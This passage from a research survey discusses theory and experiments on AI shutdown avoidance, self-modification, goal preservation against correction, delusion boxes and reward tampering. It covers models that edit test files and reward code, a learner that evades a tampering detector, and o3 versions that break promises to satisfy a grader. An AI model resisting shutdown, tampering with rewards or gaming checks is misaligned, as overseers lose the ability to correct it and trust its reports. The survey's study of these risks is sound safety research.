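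In Thornley's account, agents in the real world would not choose at random, because every option would leave some chance of every run length. But neutrality would still be a problem for the robot that collects drink cans and sometimes has to go home to recharge. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, recharging takes time now in exchange for a longer run, and a neutral agent refuses that kind of trade. The designers would have to reward recharging separately or define shutdown to exclude a flat battery. None of these papers works through this case.

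### The case for vulnerable agents

Some researchers want agents to care more about their own survival. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that future robots should be vulnerable, meaning that events can damage their sensors, motors or policy, and mortal, meaning that some damage is permanent. They argue that these robots should also have a drive to maintain themselves.

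Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that has to survive for a long time in an unpredictable world must keep its options open, so it needs a causal model of itself and its surroundings that still works when conditions change. Other agents affect which options remain. If cooperation keeps more options open than conflict does, the agent has a reason to protect others, and may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. The researchers also expect such an agent to avoid drastic gambles, because it will have learned that some losses are permanent.

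The evidence that vulnerability leads agents to care about others is thin. In one simulation cited as support, two agents each had to keep their internal state in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's condition, and observing the partner's state was not enough. In another, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let a pet move more, but only when its representation included the pet's states. In both cases, the designers had built the other party into what the agent was trying to maintain or maximise. The results suggest that designers can extend a drive for self-maintenance to others, but not that vulnerability produces care by itself.

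Such a drive also gives the agent a direct reason to avoid its off switch. The paper defines a terminal state as one from which the agent can no longer affect anything, and its agents are meant to avoid those states. Shutdown counts as terminal from the agent's own perspective, even if people could restart the machine, because the agent's influence falls to zero. By Thornley's first theorem, an agent with this preference and the other required properties would try to prevent the switch from being pressed. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share human priorities. That is possible, but they offer no evidence that shared vulnerability would outweigh the drive to stay on.

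### What the agent must know about its hardware

These theories require very different amounts of self-knowledge.

| Theory | What the agent must be able to predict |
|---|---|
| Death in universal agents | Which actions end its percepts, or lead to zero reward for ever |
| Off-switch game | That a press cancels its plan, and that the person's choice depends on whether the plan is good |
| Payment for shutdown, and Thornley's theorems | How its actions change the chance of a press, and what follows with and without one |
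| Neutral agents | What each option would achieve for each length of run |
| Vulnerable agents | The condition of its sensors, motors and policy, and how far it can trust its own predictions |

Only the last of these requires anything like the detailed body models that robots learn. For the others, it is often enough for the agent to link some event to having no further influence. The household robot needs to predict only that no more litter will reach the bin after the switch is pressed. It can do this without knowing where its computer is or what the switch disconnects.

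Thornley contrasts such an agent with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. People can shut MuZero down whatever its goals are, because it almost certainly doesn't know that they could and has no way to stop them. The first reason no longer applies to an agent that has learned from text that machines stop when someone unplugs them, even if it has never studied its own hardware. It would probably need to know more about the switch to disable it physically, but talking its owner out of pressing it would require knowledge of the owner.

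## Theories of agents that can change their own goals or reward signal

The agents in these theories of shutdown keep the same goal while they run. But an embedded agent stores its utility function, which ranks possible futures, in its own hardware, and may be able to change that function. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it judges a future in which its goal is different.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

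*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose actions have two parts. One part does something in the world, such as picking up a wrapper. The other selects the utility function, or the entire policy, that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that selects the one it already has leaves itself unchanged. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a learning agent still follows one fixed rule for turning experience into actions.

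Suppose the household robot again earns 0.6 points per step for honest work. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so working forever is worth 6 points. The robot finds a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. After running the command, it would have no reason to work and would idle, which is worth nothing by the original utility function. The value of the rewrite, counted from the next step, depends on the kind of agent.

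A hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have at the time. It expects 1 point per step forever, a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so it runs the command.

An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore expects to keep working after the rewrite and values the rewrite at 6, the same as leaving itself unchanged, so it may or may not run the command.

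A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its rewritten self will idle, so it values the rewrite at 0 and declines it.

In symbols, the three values at step t are

$$V^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}\Big], \quad V^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big], \quad V^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big]$$

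where γ is the discount (0.9 in the example), $u_t$ is the present utility function and $u_{k+1}$ is the one the agent selects at step k. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ covers futures in which the present policy stays in charge, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ covers futures in which each newly selected policy takes over.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to always select the utility function that gives everything the top score. An ignorant agent expects the same value whichever self-modification it chooses, so it could damage its own program without expecting any loss. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function.

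The last proof compares the realistic agent's present policy with a new one that would do worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, the new policy has a lower expected value and the agent doesn't select it. It can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way. Designers therefore don't need to punish self-modification, which would be hard to do without also ruling out useful changes.

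The ignorant and realistic agents have the same goal. The difference between 6 and 0 comes entirely from a prediction about how the robot will behave with a different stored program, which is one of the six parts of a full self-model. AIXI lacks this prediction because its formula assumes that the same rule will choose every later action. Adding the prediction to a world model may not be enough, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent could still ignore self-modification when planning.

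### When a rewrite changes more than the goal

These results assume that self-modification leaves the agent's beliefs intact. They also assume that what happens next depends on what the agent does in the world, not on what its program contains. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internal parts are secure.

Physical damage can break the assumption. The robot's utility function, map of the room and record of past observations may all be on the same memory chip, and a crude attempt to change one could corrupt the others. Suppose a faster program would raise the robot's earnings from 0.6 to 0.63 points per step, but installing it carries a 10% risk of wiping the map, after which the robot would earn nothing. The expected value of the change is 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67 points, less than the 6 points from doing nothing. A realistic agent that assumed its knowledge was safe would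 correctly predict its future goals but overlook the possible loss of the map, so it would value the change at 6.3 points and go ahead.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), drop the assumption that an agent's memory is perfect and treat it as part of the environment, which can therefore alter the memory. They find that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal, although theories of ideal agents usually assume that a fixed rule is good enough.

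The assumption can also fail without any damage. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues split it into conditions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If the owner's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the agent may make the change just to see the reaction.

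The theory also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification does. A real robot would have to learn this by experimenting on itself, and some of the experiments would be hard to reverse. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next one to relax.

### Protecting a goal from its owner

A realistic agent refuses a good rewrite for the same reason it refuses a bad one. Suppose the owner realises that the robot has been throwing away recycling, and wants to install a better utility function. The robot predicts that its corrected self would earn only 0.2 points per step by the old function. It therefore values accepting the correction at 2 and carrying on unchanged at 6, so it prefers to carry on. Goal preservation of this kind can also give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

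The problem also affects agents designed to learn their goal gradually by updating their utility function. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic version of such an agent to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its score in the short run.

One family of remedies is meant to remove the agent's stake in whether the change happens. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways to adjust an agent's reward so that the agent is indifferent to some event, such as someone turning it off. The adjustments are simple enough to apply to a reward that nobody fully understands, and the indifference should last even if the agent becomes more capable than its controllers.

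An ignorant agent already has some of this indifference, because it expects to behave the same way whatever the owner installs. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* reports that some standard learning agents may ignore the possibility that someone will modify their actions, which makes them easier to correct. Q-learning, a common algorithm, is a likely example. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action at every later step, even if somebody will override it. The same gap in self-knowledge could also let an agent damage itself.

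### The delusion box

A realistic agent has no reason to rewrite its utility function, but it may have a reason to falsify the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. A realistic agent would not type the command, because it would then win fewer games. But it might alter the chess program so that every game appeared to be a win.

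*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this kind of deception with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and at each step the agent can program it to turn the real observation into any other. At first it passes everything through unchanged. The film that the household robot plays in front of its camera is a crude delusion box.

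They consider four ideal agents, modelled on AIXI, that differ in what they want:

- One wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- One wants to reach a goal that its designers defined by what the agent observes. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- One wants to predict its observations correctly. It programs the box to show something easy to predict.
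- One wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It does not use the box consistently, because observations that it wrote itself would stop it from learning about the more complicated world outside.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the agent gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest behaviour earns the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

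$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The threshold is about 71% for a robot that expects 0.6 points per step from honest work, and close to 100% for one that already earns almost full points.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program can only be replaced by one that always shows itself a reward of 0. A fully informed agent that wants reward then behaves exactly like one that wants only to keep its program intact, because it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program is unchanged. It can fake the reward and leave its other observations accurate, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking agent generally has to falsify more of what it sees, and may first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

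Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results without fully proving them, and the survival result depends on their choice of what replaces the agent. Everitt and colleagues regard an agent that cares only about its own survival as the worst outcome of hedonistic self-modification, but the agent might instead end up not caring whether anyone shuts it down.

### Scoring a model of the world

The first three agents use the delusion box because they judge success by what they observe. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent judge success by what it believes is happening. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model:

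$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and $u_q$ is the utility of each possibility. People also often judge a situation by what they believe is happening, rather than by what they see. An owner who believes that their dogs are resting happily in the kitchen can be content without seeing them, and would not be more content after watching a film of happy dogs. A household robot with this kind of utility function would have a model that included the screen it had put in front of its camera, so litter in a film shown on that screen would not count toward its utility.

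Hibbard illustrates the idea with a tiny world of three switches. They run through a fixed cycle, except that one has a 1% chance of going the wrong way at each step. The agent can see two switches and earns a point whenever it matches the position of the third, which it can work out from the other two. It can also replace its readings with any others. If it does, it can still guess the third switch correctly 99% of the time after its first missed reading, but its guesses get worse as more errors go unseen. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave its readings alone, because accurate readings help it earn points.

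This reason doesn't apply in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by going blind. A bigger limitation is that designers must specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. They might ask for "litter in the bin" or, in one of Hibbard's examples, for a named person to be healthy. The agent then has to find something in its model that fits the description, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing.

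In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This applies to models that are generally poor, but a robot could model its surroundings very well and still match "litter in the bin" to "litter in view of the camera". Its model would then lead it to play the film.

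Hibbard also proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent has an optimal policy that never modifies its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, which rate some policies that do modify it as equally good. They therefore set out to prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe.

### Two kinds of tampering and their remedies

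The household robot can therefore get undeserved points in two ways, by changing the scoring program or by feeding it false pictures. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine which designs give an agent a reason to do either. They use causal influence diagrams, which are charts of boxes and arrows that show the agent's decisions, what those decisions can affect and the rewards that follow. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise.

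In the diagram for the household robot, one path runs from its actions through the litter in the bin to its points, and another runs through the scoring program. The designers want the robot to use only the first path, so they need to remove the second. A diagram can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper, but it can't prove that an agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

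To protect the scoring program, the robot can evaluate every future state with the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state at step t and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that step, then a robot planning at step k replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

A later change to the reward function no longer adds points by itself, but it can still affect what the robot will do. Designers therefore have to decide whether the robot should consider that effect. If it does, it reasons like a realistic agent and protects its reward function. Otherwise, it reasons like an ignorant agent and has no reason to protect or change the function.

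Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user's square, which is on the direct route to the rocks and diamonds, corrects the function. On other squares, the agent can itself change the reward for each object.

| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
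|---|---|
| Whatever reward it observes | Sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects both |
| Its current reward function, predicting how a change would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring such changes | Passes the user without touching the settings, and collects diamonds |
| The user's intended reward, with the user's correction as evidence about it | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
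| The reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, and collects them |

The third agent succeeds partly because the user is on its path, and it would not have planned a detour to be corrected. The last two agents can plan for corrections in advance, but they have other weaknesses. An agent with a strong incentive to learn what its user wants might forcibly interrogate the user. It might also dismiss a genuine correction if its designers misspecified how people express their wishes, much like the robot in the off-switch game that is uncertain about the wrong things.

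None of this stops the robot from playing a film to an untouched scoring program. One of two remedies that Everitt and colleagues discuss is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so the scoring program can account for the robot having put up a screen. If a fixed policy reliably does the task, there must be a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy. But designers who could write that function could usually program the policy directly, so the result is more useful for showing that a solution is possible than as a method.

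The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. The scoring program must then keep reading those beliefs correctly as the agent learns. Suppose a robot stores 90% confidence that the bin is full as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring program that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. A robot that foresaw this might try to stop its model from improving. Everitt and colleagues show that planning as if the present model will stay in use removes this incentive, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the robot's actions.

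An agent's incentive to tamper also depends on how its sensors are set up. A robot that uses the same camera for scoring and navigation would navigate worse if it covered the camera, but it could cover a separate scoring camera without this drawback.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

These designs matter only if trained agents would otherwise seek reward for its own sake. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that sufficiently advanced ones probably would. For their idealised agent, which infers its goal from its rewards and plans to achieve it, the argument needs six premises, given here with the household robot as the example:

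1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of how its world works. For the robot, these include "points come from litter in the bin" and "points come from the number in the score register".
2. It understands what it could gain from testing an explanation, and acts on this understanding.
3. The way it learns doesn't strongly favour the explanation its designers had in mind.
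4. A test that would separate the two explanations costs little, whichever is correct.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, and no theoretical argument rules out intervening in its reward, it can probably find a way to intervene.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four premises, the agent arrives at the wrong goal. The robot could play a film in front of the camera once. If points arrive while the bin stays empty, the robot can rule out the litter explanation. It has no test that could rule out the register explanation, because the points do come from the register. The last two premises concern whether the agent can then gain and keep control of the register.

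An earlier paper led by Cohen, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), raises the same ambiguity. It proposes putting the agent in a closed room and having it optimize only for reward in the present episode, so that it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. In the 2022 paper, Cohen and his co-authors raise concerns about this kind of short-sightedness and the other remedies they discuss, such as having an agent imitate people or avoid risks.

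The fifth premise fails for systems with only a few simple actions, but internet access could give an advanced agent many complex ones, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out. The third premise is harder to assess because nobody knows in general which explanations a large neural network will favour.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This conclusion goes well beyond tampering, because it also requires the agent to care about reward far into the future and to keep removing even small threats to that reward, however much harm this does. An agent that cared only about immediate reward could tamper without planning to remove such threats.

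### Turner's reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the idea that an agent trained with reward will usually come to want reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The essay mainly concerns methods that make actions followed by high reward more likely by adjusting the network directly, without a separate world model for planning.

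In Turner's account, reward changes an agent but does not specify its goals. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it does not automatically have a reason to press the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning the earlier rewards.

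A robot that has come to care about rubbish might have a reason not to press its reward button. It could predict that pressing the button would train it to do so again, and that it would then collect less rubbish. A realistic agent reasons the same way about rewriting its utility function. The robot needs a fairly detailed self-model to predict how a reward would change its future policy. Without one, it might press the button while exploring and get into the habit. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from an agent until it can predict the effects of pressing it.

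One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their goal. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. These examples show that selection alone does not settle what an agent will want, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward, because its formula requires it to, and that some people care about reward for its own sake.

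Both sides can accept that an advanced robot would discover that its points come from a register. They disagree about whether the robot is trying to achieve whatever its reward turns out to measure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne treat reward as evidence about a goal that the agent is still trying to identify, so the discovery changes what the agent pursues. In Turner's view, reward has already shaped what the agent pursues, and the agent only learns something about its training from the discovery.

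Which description fits may depend on the training. An agent that only ever collects rubbish can do well by caring about rubbish. But if an agent has to master hundreds of unrelated games, the score may be the only thing the games have in common, and Turner allows that this breadth could strengthen thoughts about reward. The 2022 essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned about reward from text, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

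Even if Turner is right, an agent could still tamper. The essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it did not endorse. The robot might lock the button away and never press it. An agent can therefore satisfy the third item on the checklist for tampering by foresight if it values something that a future reward might train it to stop valuing, even if it doesn't value reward itself.

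Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests testing a trained robot by offering it a choice between full points with an empty bin and no points with a full one. A single choice would prove little, because a robot that had once earned points by bumping its camera might repeat the movement. Researchers would need to offer the choice in many situations the robot had not met in training, with a different way of getting the points each time.

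## Training experiments in which the reward can be altered

Researchers can offer a trained agent a choice between points and litter only in a world where it can get one without the other. In most simulated training worlds, tampering can't separate the two, because the reward is computed and delivered outside the simulated world. An agent that steers a simulated boat can exploit a badly chosen reward, but it can't reach the memory of the computer that runs the race. The fact that it doesn't tamper is therefore no evidence of what it would do if it could.

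Kumar and colleagues point out that researchers usually use the same number to train an agent and to measure how well it is doing, so if the agent corrupted the number, the researchers would see only a high score. An experiment on tampering therefore needs a second score that never reaches the agent.

### Small worlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learns from a visible reward, and a hidden performance score measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

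In one world, the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered. The plants keep drying out, but one cell contains a bucket, and an agent standing there sees every plant as watered. The bucket is a crude delusion box. In the terms Everitt and colleagues later used, the agent tampers with the reward function's inputs, not the function itself. In another world, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a track, and it can keep earning points by going back and forth over a single arrow. This is reward hacking without tampering, because the reward function works as written.

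Two more worlds involve the agent's own off switch and program. In one, a cell in a warehouse corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a short detour to press a button. In the other, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points, but drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50.

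The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to use the bucket and to cheat in the boat race. In the corridor, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. A2C learns from what happens under its own policy, including the interruptions. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as if the best moves will always follow, so the interruptions did not lower the value it gave its own choices. This was true only after the researchers changed the software to record the move the interruption forced on the agent instead of the move the agent had proposed.

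The same assumption led Rainbow to drink in the whisky world, because it valued drinking as if it would then walk straight to the gold. A version that learned from the moves it actually made avoided the whisky. Rainbow's error about its own future behaviour therefore made it both indifferent to its off switch and careless about changes to its program.

Trial and error reinforced all of this behaviour, and the researchers did not look for a self-model in the networks. They told the agent whether it had drunk the whisky, and Rainbow drank it anyway. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of these worlds and adds text versions set in ordinary office software. It describes the flask as an "item" worth 5 points and omits the effect on later moves, so an agent that has learned from reading what whisky does can't foresee the harm and has to discover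 it.

### A reward stored in movable blocks

In the tomato world, the agent could alter only what it saw. In REALab, a three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built in 2020, the agent can alter the reward itself. REALab has no separate reward channel. The software represents each reward as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent learns from whatever distance it then reads.

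Suppose a reward of 1 places the second block one unit to the right of the first. Moving the second block changes only the next reading, because the software repositions that block at every step. If the agent pushes the first block five units to the left, every later reading is five points too high.

The main task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Kumar and colleagues describe three kinds of learner. The first learned from rewards. It went straight to the blocks, carried them about and ignored the apples. The second learned by imitating a demonstrator, and it collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third received advice on the long-term value of each action and tried to maximise only the value given in the next piece of advice. It collected apples until its route passed close to a block, then used the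 block to raise its reading.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove the incentive to touch the blocks. In their method, a supervisor rates how desirable an action is, given its long-term consequences. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy and asks for a rating of one while it carries out the other.

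Suppose the household robot can collect litter, which its owner rates 1, or push the blocks, which the owner rates 0. Pushing the blocks adds 10 to the next reading. If the owner rates whatever the robot does, the robot reads 1 after collecting litter and 10 after pushing the blocks, so it learns to push. Suppose instead that the robot asks about one action and performs another, and currently pushes the blocks half the time. It gets the extra 10 points half the time, whichever action it asked about. On average it reads 6 for "collect litter" and 5 for "push the blocks", so collecting litter still scores one point higher.

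In symbols, the average change to the policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

where k is the action the agent asks about in state s, δ is its true rating, and $c_{s'}$ is the error that tampering adds in the next state. The gradient term is the direction that makes k more likely. The error drops out because it does not depend on k and the gradient averages to zero, since a policy can't make every action more likely at once.

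The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever more than 10 points away from the true value.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
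| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered from outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from accidental knocks. The better decoupled learner tampered no more often than that.

Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. A learner trained to maximize only its next rating gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a block. It also received better feedback, because its ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Few owners could supply such ratings for a new task. Decoupling itself accounts for the drop from 26% to 12% in one pair of learners and from 18% to 6% in the other.

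The proof also assumes that tampering raises or lowers every rating by the same amount. If pushing the blocks replaced each rating with a constant, the robot would learn nothing. If the robot could persuade its owner that pushing the blocks was good, the error would depend on the question and no longer cancel out.

When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary learner that had trained without it, the detector caught every episode of tampering. But a learner that trained against the detector found a more gradual way to move the blocks, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that penalties would lead an agent to search for methods the penalties did not cover, and this learner found one by simple trial and error.

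None of these learners planned with a separate model of the world. Their training reinforced the tampering, much as electric current reinforced lever pressing in Olds's rats. An agent that heads straight for the blocks might represent them as the source of its reward, but the researchers measured only how far the readings drifted, not what the networks had learned about the blocks.

### Language models that change their tests

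A language model has already read about rewards, tests and the code that runs them before its reinforcement learning begins. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then small deceptions, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training had not reinforced this act, so the model must have generalised from milder ones. It may have predicted that the edit would bring a higher reward, or merely extended a habit of editing whatever file recorded its success.

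In more recent work, training has directly reinforced tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on programming tasks. The models earned reward whenever their code passed a set of tests, and both learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in four games, including one on reward tampering, models often learned to exploit loopholes without being told to.

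Rewarding one kind of misconduct can encourage others. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study of Anthropic's production training, led by Monte MacDiarmid, as evidence that models rewarded for hacking also misbehave in situations unlike their training. In that study, training reinforced the hacking but not the misconduct that followed from it. Developers can try to prevent this spread through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted behaviour.

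A model that edits a test file has evidently learned that the edit works, but it may not have a general idea of a grader, the process that scores its answers.

### Whose side a model takes

Højmark and colleagues set out to measure that general idea. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model with a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests is a reward hacker but may not be a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly while it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

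They separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy an example.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
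3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the code they wrote.

If f is a style, such as double quotation marks, G is the grader and D is the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is the share of answers that use the style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The other party is essential. A model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them because it assumed that users liked them too.

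The researchers used documents because a model might not believe such a statement in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, but the model trained to please the user appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks.

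They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little during training. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

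Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

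Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing foresight. The two copies differed only in what they had read, and neither had earned reward for acting on it, so trial and error cannot explain the difference between them. But training had apparently strengthened the general tendency to side with the grader. On the checklist for tampering by foresight, the result supports the idea that a model can represent its reward channel and act as if it values the outcome. It doesn't show that a model can affect the channel, because these models had no chance to change the grader. They satisfied what they took to be its preferences, which is not tampering. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained.

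A belief about what the grader prefers is also not a model of the computer or program that does the grading. However, Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from inside a network, Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 has different internal states for training environments that are easier to exploit and those that are harder. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation influenced what it did.

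The two models that had learned to change their tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned changing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general than how to change them.

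All the evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The models also sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs in complicated settings, so a gap may be small only because the documents had little effect.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its main term is

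$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

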